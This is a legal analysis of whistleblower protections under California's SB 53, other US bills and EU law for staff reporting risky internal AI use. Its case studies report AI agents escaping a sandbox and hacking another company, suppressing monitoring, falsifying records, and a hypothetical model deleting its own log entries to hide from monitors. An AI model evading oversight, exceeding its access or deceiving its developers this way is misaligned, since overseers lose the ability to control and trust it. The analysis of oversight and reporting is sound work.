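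- a developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, or a large developer made one about its compliance with its framework;
- a large developer failed to send OES a summary of its internal-use risk assessments on schedule;
- a developer failed to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it; or
- a large developer materially changed its framework and did not publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

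A statement does not count as false or misleading if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The rule is otherwise broad and is not limited to published documents. LawAI says SB 53 allows employees, for the first time, to correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks and incident reports, but only by reporting to authorities. LawAI also notes that an employee who reports a company's failure to disclose an incident may describe the incident itself.

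Because these are violations of law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports them. Section 1107.1 states explicitly that employees who are not covered keep this right. The result is a somewhat strange division:

| Who reports | A danger from a catastrophic risk, with no violation of law | A violation of SB 53's transparency duties |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected by section 1107.1 | Protected by sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 |
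| Other employee | Not protected by either section | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected by either section | Not protected by either section |

SB 53 would protect a researcher with no safety responsibilities who told the Attorney General that the company published its reasons for a framework change a month late. But if the same researcher had good evidence that an internal model might soon help someone build a biological weapon, neither section would protect a report of that danger alone. The researcher would do better to look for a related violation, since a company that ignores a serious danger may well have departed from its framework or misled the public about how it manages risk.

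SB 53 protects reports of violations even when the risk is not catastrophic, so its protection is wider than some critics suggest. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, but that threshold applies only to reports of danger.

However, how useful the violation route is depends partly on how detailed a company's commitments are, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in a framework. If a company commits to running a particular test before staff use a model, an employee can tell whether it did. An employee whose company commits only to "appropriate" measures has little specific to report.

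The September 2025 amendments to the bill also narrowed this route. They dropped the independent audits, so an employee cannot report that a company skipped one or misled the auditor. Any employee could have compared a public risk assessment with what they had seen at work, but the amendments replaced those assessments with confidential summaries. Probably only a few people at the company will have read a summary, and an employee who has not read it will rarely have reasonable cause to believe that it is misleading.

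Protection for both kinds of report depends on who receives them. Section 1107.1 does not list OES as a recipient, even though companies report incidents to OES. LawAI calls this unusual, but notes that employees can report legal violations to OES under section 1102.5, which protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency. It is unclear whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Neither section expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

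### Lower thresholds elsewhere

New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of much smaller dangers than SB 53 does. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees and does not require a violation. It protects someone who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and significant harm to even one person can be enough. An engineer in New York who fears that a model could harm ten patients would not have to argue that it might harm more than 50.

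According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, into line with SB 53, though some differences remain. For reports of danger, New York's older whistleblower law is more important than the RAISE Act.

Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), it requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. The audits give outsiders another source of information, and the requirement creates a new kind of violation that employees could notice. SB 53 would not protect a report about a breach of the Illinois law, so an employee there would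 depend on that state's own whistleblower rules.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report "AI security vulnerabilities" or "AI violations". According to Sayidali and colleagues, its defining feature is that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law.

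The federal bill's wording is almost the same as SB 53's "specific and substantial danger", but only SB 53 requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines that term. The federal bill also adds national security, which SB 53's test does not mention. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. They think someone at OpenAI who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body would have had uncertain protection under current law, because private-sector rules mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing.

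A lower threshold could also lead to more unimportant reports for officials to sort through. This seems acceptable for internal AI use, because OES learns so little about ordinary problems inside these companies that even reports of moderate dangers would be informative. Employees would also still need a reasonable basis for their reports.

When the bill tracker LegisLetter last updated its page on *S. 1792* in June 2026, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day of its introduction. That same month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of getting a vote. They also preferred the amendment's wording because it covers contractors.

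### Federal bills that could override SB 53

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts) it. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI legislation conflicts with national policy. Dunne, writing for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, finds that the order led several states to withdraw or narrow legislation but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

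Congress could do more, and several proposals would replace state rules on frontier AI with federal ones, though they treat whistleblowers differently. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. It would also restrict, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which called the draft's prospects uncertain.

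In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has no whistleblower section. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill's preemption clause targets. The clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks.

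The whistleblower rules in SB 53 might partly survive this. The bill's preemption clause concerns what developers must disclose, and an employee who warns the Attorney General is not disclosing anything on the developer's behalf, so covered employees could argue that California still protects their reports of danger. Section 1102.5 should also survive, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. But if California could no longer enforce its rules on frameworks, summaries and incident reports, employees would have few violations of SB 53 left to report.

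Employees might instead be able to report violations of the new federal duties, some of which are stricter than California's. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an annual outside audit. It would also treat theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. An employee who knew of an unreported loss of control could then report a clear violation without having to predict how many people it could harm. However, the bill itself does not protect whistleblowers, so that employee would still depend on state law, or on Congress passing Grassley's proposal separately.

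The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version ahead of the full text, Targeted News Service reported. Senators have been negotiating their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state AI laws, writes Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

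## Which reports EU law protects

The EU has no whistleblower law specifically for AI companies, so employees there rely on the Whistleblower Directive, which protects people in many industries who report breaches of EU law. The Directive covers far more people than SB 53 and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. But it protects only reports of breaches, so an employee who reports a dangerous internal model has no protection under it if the company has broken no EU rule. Protection for reports about internal AI use therefore depends largely on whether the AI Act applies to that use, which remains unsettled.

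### How the AI Act and the Directive fit together

Article 87 of the AI Act connects the two laws. It says the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, *Article 87*. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 87 did not apply until the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

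Before then, an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act could use the Directive only if the same facts fell within an area it already covered. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the European Commission's view was that some cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security did. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) goes further in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it all along.

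The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones parts of the AI Act but leaves Article 87 unchanged and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date. It delays the main rules for high-risk systems, meaning those used in certain sensitive areas or in regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it took effect on 27 July 2026. The delay still affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company cannot breach the high-risk rules before they apply.

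It is less clear whether each member state had to change its own law. A directive instructs governments to legislate, so an employee in Dublin or Paris would normally sue under Irish or French law. An annex to the Whistleblower Directive lists many of the EU laws it covers. When the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, it also amended the Directive. For the AI Act, it relied on Article 87 instead. A country that protects reports about any breach of EU law probably needs no new legislation, but one that copied the annex as a closed list may have left the AI Act out.

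Koivula and Koch wrote in a July 2025 guide for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that member states had yet to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws and that some might be late. They also cited a 2024 Commission report that found weaknesses in several countries' laws, both in the breaches they covered and in their protection against retaliation. An employee in a country that is late could argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because the AI Act, as a regulation, takes effect without national legislation. The employee could also use AIWI's product safety argument. Relying on either argument would be less safe than relying on a national law that names the AI Act.

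### Who can report

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former staff can report what they learned before they left, and job applicants can report what they learned during recruitment.

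The Directive also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. Koivula and Koch note that only individuals count as helpers, so an organisation that advises a whistleblower does not qualify.

EU law protects several groups that SB 53 leaves out, such as contractors, outside evaluators and policy staff with no responsibility for safety incidents. It also covers reports of breaches at other organisations that the whistleblower deals with through work. An employee of an American AI company's European subsidiary should therefore be protected when reporting breaches by the parent company.

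The Directive does not override rules on classified information or legal privilege, and it leaves national security to member states. Privilege could be a problem for a developer's lawyers, who may be among the few people to have read both the internal risk assessments and what the company told regulators.

### What they can report, and how sure they must be

A breach can be an unlawful act or failure to act, or conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule while respecting its wording. The whistleblower's information can include "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have happened or are "very likely to occur", and about attempts to conceal them. For example, an evaluator who learns that the company will release a model in Europe next week without a required risk assessment does not have to wait for the release before reporting it. An employee who only thinks the company might someday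 skip the assessment would have a weaker case.

The whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when reporting, that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. As under SB 53, an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts does not remove protection. The scope requirement appears to excuse some mistakes about the law as well. This matters for reports about internal AI use, because an employee can hardly be certain about a legal question that specialists have not settled.

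An employee can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office qualify for protection on the same conditions as reports to national authorities. People who report anonymously keep their protection if someone later identifies them.

The AI Office accepts some reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information through its whistleblower tool on activities "that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", in addition to possible violations of the AI Act. An employee who reports such a danger, but not a breach, could therefore have no claim if the company retaliates.

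### Going public

Unlike SB 53, the Directive sometimes protects people who go to the press or publish information themselves. One way to qualify is to report to an authority first, with or without reporting inside the company beforehand. The employee may then go public if nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or up to six when the authority has good reason to need longer.

An employee can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, perhaps because the company might destroy evidence or the authority is itself involved.

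Under EU law, being ignored by managers is not enough to protect an employee who goes public. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in would have needed to contact an authority first or show that one of the exceptions applied, even if EU law had covered them. Koivula and Koch add that countries have implemented these rules differently, often with restrictions that make publication a last resort.

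### Which AI Act duties matter for internal use

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained program, while a system combines one or more models with the interfaces, tools and other software people need to use them. A company can therefore give staff a new system built on a model it already has.

The duties most relevant to catastrophic harm apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks these providers must address.

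The AI Act's rules for systems are much less useful here. The high-risk rules have been postponed, and the rules that the AI Office has begun to enforce mainly ban certain harmful practices and require companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. An internal coding agent that evades the developer's monitoring would probably violate neither kind of rule. An employee who wants to report it therefore needs the duties for *models* to apply, even if the Act covers the system.

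According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This should rarely affect reports about the newest internal models.

### Whether internal use triggers those duties

The most detailed analysis is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary that he revised in May 2026. He examines four ways in which a company can come under the AI Act:

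| Term in the AI Act | What it applies to | What it means | How internal use might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | Systems and models | Supplying something for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market, as part of a commercial activity | A developer makes a model available for use in its own business |
| Putting into service | Systems | Supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to a user or for the provider's own use | Staff in an EU office start using an internal research agent |
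| Use by a deployer | Systems | Using a system under one's own authority, with an establishment or location in the EU | The EU office uses a coding agent that its parent company built in California |
| Use of output in the EU | Systems | Running a system outside the EU when people use its output inside the EU | Staff in Paris work with research that an internal system produced in California |

"Putting into service" fits internal use best because its definition expressly includes the provider's own use. But it applies to systems, and the duties the employee needs apply to models. Pistillo connects the two in this way:

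1. A developer that wants a model to do useful work gives it tools and access to the company's computers, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When staff in the EU begin to use that system, the developer puts it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97 of the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.
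4. The duties for models therefore apply.

Kwon and Casper also think this would cover most models that developers use internally for real work. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. He also argues that under the opposite reading, the AI Act would oddly cover internal systems built on simpler models but not those built on the most powerful ones.

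The 2026 amendments slightly support this view. They make the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including when the company also deploys the system. Legislators evidently expected some developers to use their own systems. But the provision determines who supervises a system, not whether a particular internal use triggers the duties for models.

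One argument against coverage is that the article defining the AI Act's scope mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, which suggests that the Act doesn't cover a model kept in-house. Pistillo notes a similar point in another chapter of the same commentary. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

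Under an exception in Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this passage only in a footnote, but it is the AI Act's most direct statement about internal use.

A model that summarises meeting notes would probably meet both conditions. The exception is harder to apply to a model that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial product, because the company may no longer be able to build the product without it. The company could reply that the model is not essential to anything it sells today. Even if a model is not essential, it would be hard to argue that people's rights are unaffected when it breaks into another company's servers. The exception also makes most sense if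 other internal use can trigger the duties, since there would otherwise be little to exempt.

A more general weakness is that Pistillo's third step depends on a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. A developer could argue that recital 97 would override the articles by extending the duties to models that never reached any market. Pistillo also considers whether using a model in one's own business is enough to place it on the market. He finds this less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

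The case for coverage seems stronger when European staff use a model with extensive access for commercial work, and much weaker when only a small research team in California uses the model. Still, Pistillo calls the matter an open question, Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested, and Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether EU law protects reports of risks that arise only from internal use.

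### Research and testing

Even if the AI Act generally covers internal use, it has two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering the work that leads up to internal use but not the use itself. But internal use may have no clear start date, so a company could say for months that a model is still in development.

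Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 clarifies that other AI systems used in research remain covered, and it treats product-oriented research separately. The Act defines neither kind of research.

To tell scientific work from product-oriented work, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would count as scientific, as would a model built to examine how neural networks work inside. Using AI to fix weaknesses in commercial models, or to run the company's chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented and therefore covered.

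Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is a huge project but clearly scientific, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A discovery made in pure research may also end up in the next commercial model. Still, it would be difficult to show that science was the *sole* purpose of most internal use at a large AI company.

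In the Hugging Face incident, nearly all the agents ran on a research model not meant for release and were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could try to invoke either exclusion. The others ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI offered that model in the EU, the duties for models applied to it regardless of whether they cover internal use. EU law might then have protected a whistleblower who reported a breach involving the few agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not one involving the rest.

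### Models the company also releases

Whether internal use alone triggers the AI Act matters less for a model that reaches the EU market because, according to Pistillo, providers of such models have separate duties that extend to risks during development, before release. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six weeks without assessing its risks, then releases it in Europe. An employee could report the missing assessment without having to argue that internal use alone was enough. If the release was still imminent, the employee could report that a breach was very likely to occur. Employees could not rely on these duties if the model never left the company.

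The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps providers show they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about internal use. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. In its report on a model, a signatory must outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

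Employees can compare these concrete promises with what they see at work, but a company that breaks one does not automatically breach EU law. The 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and Kwon and Casper note that this code applies only to models already within the AI Act's scope. An employee would have to show that the broken promise also pointed to a breach of the AI Act, for instance because the company had no other way of assessing the risk.

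The Code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. The second example is broader than the Directive in one respect, because it concerns risks and does not require a breach. But these are only examples of good practice in a voluntary code, and they do not give a dismissed worker a right to sue.

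An employee in the EU who reports unsafe internal use therefore has some protection even if they are wrong about the law. The Commission's guidelines and Pistillo's analysis would help show that the employee had reasonable grounds to think the AI Act applied. A court could still disagree, especially about a research model. The employee would be in a stronger position if the report also concerned a released model or a breach of another law, such as the EU's data protection rules.

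### Staff outside the EU

Most people who see how large AI developers use their models internally work in the United States, under contracts that EU law does not govern. AIWI explains that an employee in California can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool but that the Directive does not protect them from retaliation.

American law may not fill this gap. SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign authorities, and California's general whistleblower law covers violations of American federal, state or local law. AIWI suggests that some employees could qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if their information shows that the company seriously misled shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises people to consult a lawyer before contacting the AI Office. If the same facts violate both SB 53 and the AI Act, an employee in California would be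 safer reporting the SB 53 violation to the state's Attorney General.

Protection under the Directive doesn't depend on citizenship. Koivula and Koch write that the working relationship must come under EU law, and they interpret this broadly to include people who work in the EU on a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere on an EU employment contract. AIWI mentions only whether EU law governs the contract. An American who moves to a developer's Dublin office but keeps a California contract should therefore get advice before reporting.

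When staff in EU offices use an internal tool, their use can help bring it under the AI Act. The Directive protects these staff if they report a breach, including one they learned about at work from American colleagues. It also protects colleagues who help them report or could suffer retaliation as a result, but someone employed in San Francisco under California law would have difficulty enforcing that protection against an American employer.

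A developer can avoid much of this by withholding a new model from its European offices until release, and it may have good security reasons for that. But the restriction would weaken the argument that the AI Act applies to the model's internal use, and leave fewer people whom the Directive would protect if they reported a problem.

The Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government's legislation website keeps a copy of the Directive for reference only, as it stood at the end of 2020, almost a year before member states had to put it into national law. Staff in London generally have to rely on British whistleblower law unless they have an EU employment contract.

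## Five internal problems tested under both laws

The five cases below apply the tests in SB 53 and the Whistleblower Directive to particular people. The first places an imagined engineer in the real events at OpenAI in 2026, and the other four are invented. The results are interpretations of the two laws that no court has confirmed.

### An engineer who saw the warning signs at OpenAI

In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco had reported this to California's Attorney General in June. Most of the public debate has been about whether OpenAI later had to report the break-in to the state, but whether the law protected the engineer's report is a separate question.

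Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said OpenAI had no such duty because the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, reaches the same conclusion for the laws of California, Illinois and New York.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain. They note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, and rule out the three categories that require actual harm. Late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed some of these categories, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer, has three elements, and Arnold and Llerena find each open to dispute.

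The first element is deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that agents had falsified small parts of some records. This is some evidence of deception, but it does not settle whether the agents were trying to evade OpenAI's monitoring.

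The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer.

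Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so its connection to an event that kills or injures dozens of people is remote. It did show that agents could attack an outside company without instructions. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do.

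Different tests apply to the engineer's own report. A security engineer who responded to the June alert would probably be a covered employee, while a member of the team that came across the messages in May might not be. Either would need reasonable cause to believe that the agents created a danger from a catastrophic risk. In June they could have shown that agents were moving through OpenAI's network, but they could hardly have shown that more than 50 people might die or be seriously injured. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not separately protect people who warn that a critical safety incident may be coming. It is therefore doubtful that the engineer's warning would have been protected as a report of danger.

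The engineer would have been safer reporting a violation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its sandboxes as secure, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

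The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the engineer knew in June that nobody was monitoring certain tests, and had read a company statement that they were monitored, a report to the Attorney General would probably have been protected regardless of the engineer's job.

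Section 1102.5 also covers reports of suspected crimes. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, says Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. An employee who knew of this at the time could have reported it as suspected unauthorised access to a computer. It is unclear whether a company commits a crime when its agents do this without instructions, but the employee would only have needed reasonable cause to believe that it did.

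After the break-in, an employee might also have reported OpenAI for not filing an incident report. The state's view that no report was due does not automatically defeat such a claim, because a mistaken belief can still be reasonable, and lawyers were still arguing over the definition in July. That belief would be harder to defend now that the state's position is public.

The Directive would not have helped the engineer. It did not cover breaches of the AI Act as such until 2 August 2026, and it does not protect someone who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract.

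### A skipped safety review

Suppose a large frontier developer's published framework says that a review board must approve any new model before more than 200 employees use it. To meet a deadline, a team leader gives 600 engineers access to an unreleased model, and the board never meets. The assistant who schedules the board's meetings notices that the board never approved this.

This is the easiest of the five cases under California law. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so skipping the review is a violation. The assistant has no safety duties and is not a covered employee, but section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency or to a manager with authority over them. The assistant does not have to show that the model is dangerous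 or even understand what the model does. If the board had approved the model by email, the report would be mistaken but probably still reasonable.

A company can dispute what its framework requires. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

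That dispute concerned a release, but a similar one could arise over internal use. If the framework in the invented case required a review before "extensive" use and gave no number, the company could say that use by 600 people was not extensive. The assistant would not have to win that argument to keep their protection, since a reasonable reading of the framework is enough. The company could also rewrite the framework afterwards, but that would not undo the earlier violation.

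The result is less clear at a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, because SB 53 does not require it to have a framework. If it published one voluntarily and ignored it, an employee could argue that it had violated SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban covers all frontier developers, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large ones, so the employee's report could be protected even though SB 53 provides no fine for the violation.

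In the EU, an employee would have to connect the skipped review to a duty in the AI Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because breaking a published promise is not enough. This is fairly easy if the model is already on the EU market or about to reach it. If the company will only use the model internally, the employee has to rely on the unsettled argument that internal use triggers the same duties.

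### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose a developer lets an unreleased model run AI research by itself. The model chooses experiments, changes the training code and starts new training runs. People used to review its changes, but the developer removed that step because it was slow. The developer's framework describes its approach to internal use in general terms and has never required human review, so the developer has broken no written commitment.

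An engineer worries that the model could take control of computers outside the company and destroy data there. The engineer puts the chance of this at 1 in 500 over the next year and the damage at $2 billion. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage:

1/500 × $2,000,000,000 = $4,000,000

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to the loss if the incident happens, not to the expected loss. A possible loss of $2 billion is therefore large enough, even though the expected loss is 250 times smaller than the threshold. If the threshold applied to the expected loss, the engineer would have to believe that the incident was more likely than not.

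The law sets no minimum probability. A chance of one in ten million would meet the size requirement just as well as a chance of 1 in 500, so a court needs some other way to separate serious warnings from remote ones. It would have to find it in two phrases. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the resulting danger must be "specific and substantial". The law defines none of these four words, and each side could use them:

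| Word | The engineer's argument | The company's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | AI developers warn publicly about this kind of harm | A general warning does not predict this failure |
| Material | A 1 in 500 chance of losing $2 billion is too large to ignore | An expected loss of $4 million is small |
| Specific | The report names the model, its access and the missing review | The report does not explain how the model would reach outside computers |
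| Substantial | The damage would be enormous | By the engineer's own estimate, there is a 99.8% chance that nothing happens |

The engineer has the better argument on "foreseeable". In November 2026 several advocacy groups sued five AI companies, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) collects statements by the companies and their leaders about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei has estimated about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry may be able to underwrite. These statements make it hard for the companies to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable, but they concern AI in general and do little to show that one system creates a specific danger.

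In its suit against OpenAI, California makes a more useful argument, that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General made this argument after the attack, and no court has accepted it, but it relies on facts that an employee could observe beforehand. If the engineer could show that the model had already bypassed access controls and that nobody now checked its changes, the danger would look much more specific than the 1-in-500 figure suggests.

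"Material" is harder to interpret. In securities law, the US Supreme Court has decided whether an uncertain event is material to investors by weighing its probability against its size. A court that borrowed this approach might accept the $4 million as a measure of the risk. But SB 53 is about public safety, where people often take precautions against unlikely disasters, such as grounding an aircraft that has a 1 in 500 chance of crashing.

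The type of loss the engineer expects also matters. SB 53 does not count a fall in share value as property damage, so a $2 billion drop in the developer's own valuation would not meet the threshold. Destroyed data is more likely to count, because the transparency part of the law defines property as "tangible or intangible", although the whistleblower part does not repeat that definition. Even then, the danger must be to public health or safety, so the engineer would have a stronger case if the data belonged to hospitals and its loss could seriously injure patients.

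All of this helps only a covered employee, because there is no violation for anyone else to report.

An engineer employed in the EU would not need to show a minimum amount of damage, because the Directive sets none, but would need to point to a breach, such as a failure to assess the systemic risk of removing human review. Whether that failure is a breach again depends on whether the AI Act applies to the model. The company could also invoke the exclusion for scientific research, but this would be difficult if the work mainly served to improve its next commercial model.

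### A contractor who sees a model deceive its monitors

Suppose a developer hires a red-teamer through a staffing agency in California. While preparing a test, the red-teamer looks through the records of a model that staff use for ordinary programming. The model has been deleting entries from its activity log before the monitoring software can read them. Nobody asked it to do this, and it was not being tested.

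The suit against OpenAI contains a partial parallel. Boone reports that the suit cites OpenAI's statement in early October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The invented incident fits the deception category better than the Hugging Face break-in does, because the model hid its actions from its own developer and no test was involved that could have been designed to elicit this. Real incidents may be harder to classify. According to KQED, a researcher once asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape its sandbox and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would also apply to what the model did afterwards.

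The developer would have to report the deleted entries only if they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that conceals a failed software test is less worrying than one that conceals attempts to copy its own weights. If the entries do show that increased risk, the developer has to report them even though nobody was hurt.

None of this protects the red-teamer, who is not an employee. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection. The law's ban on contracts that prevent protected reports also covers only employees, so the red-teamer could report to OES but might lose the work for doing so.

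The red-teamer could show the records to a covered employee, who would then have reasonable cause to report the danger to the Attorney General. The incident itself does not violate SB 53, and the developer has 15 days to report it, so an employee without safety duties has no violation to report on day three. If OES has received nothing by day 16, any employee can report the missed deadline.

Incident reports are confidential, so most employees would not know whether the developer had filed one. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since employees may otherwise contact the Attorney General unnecessarily.

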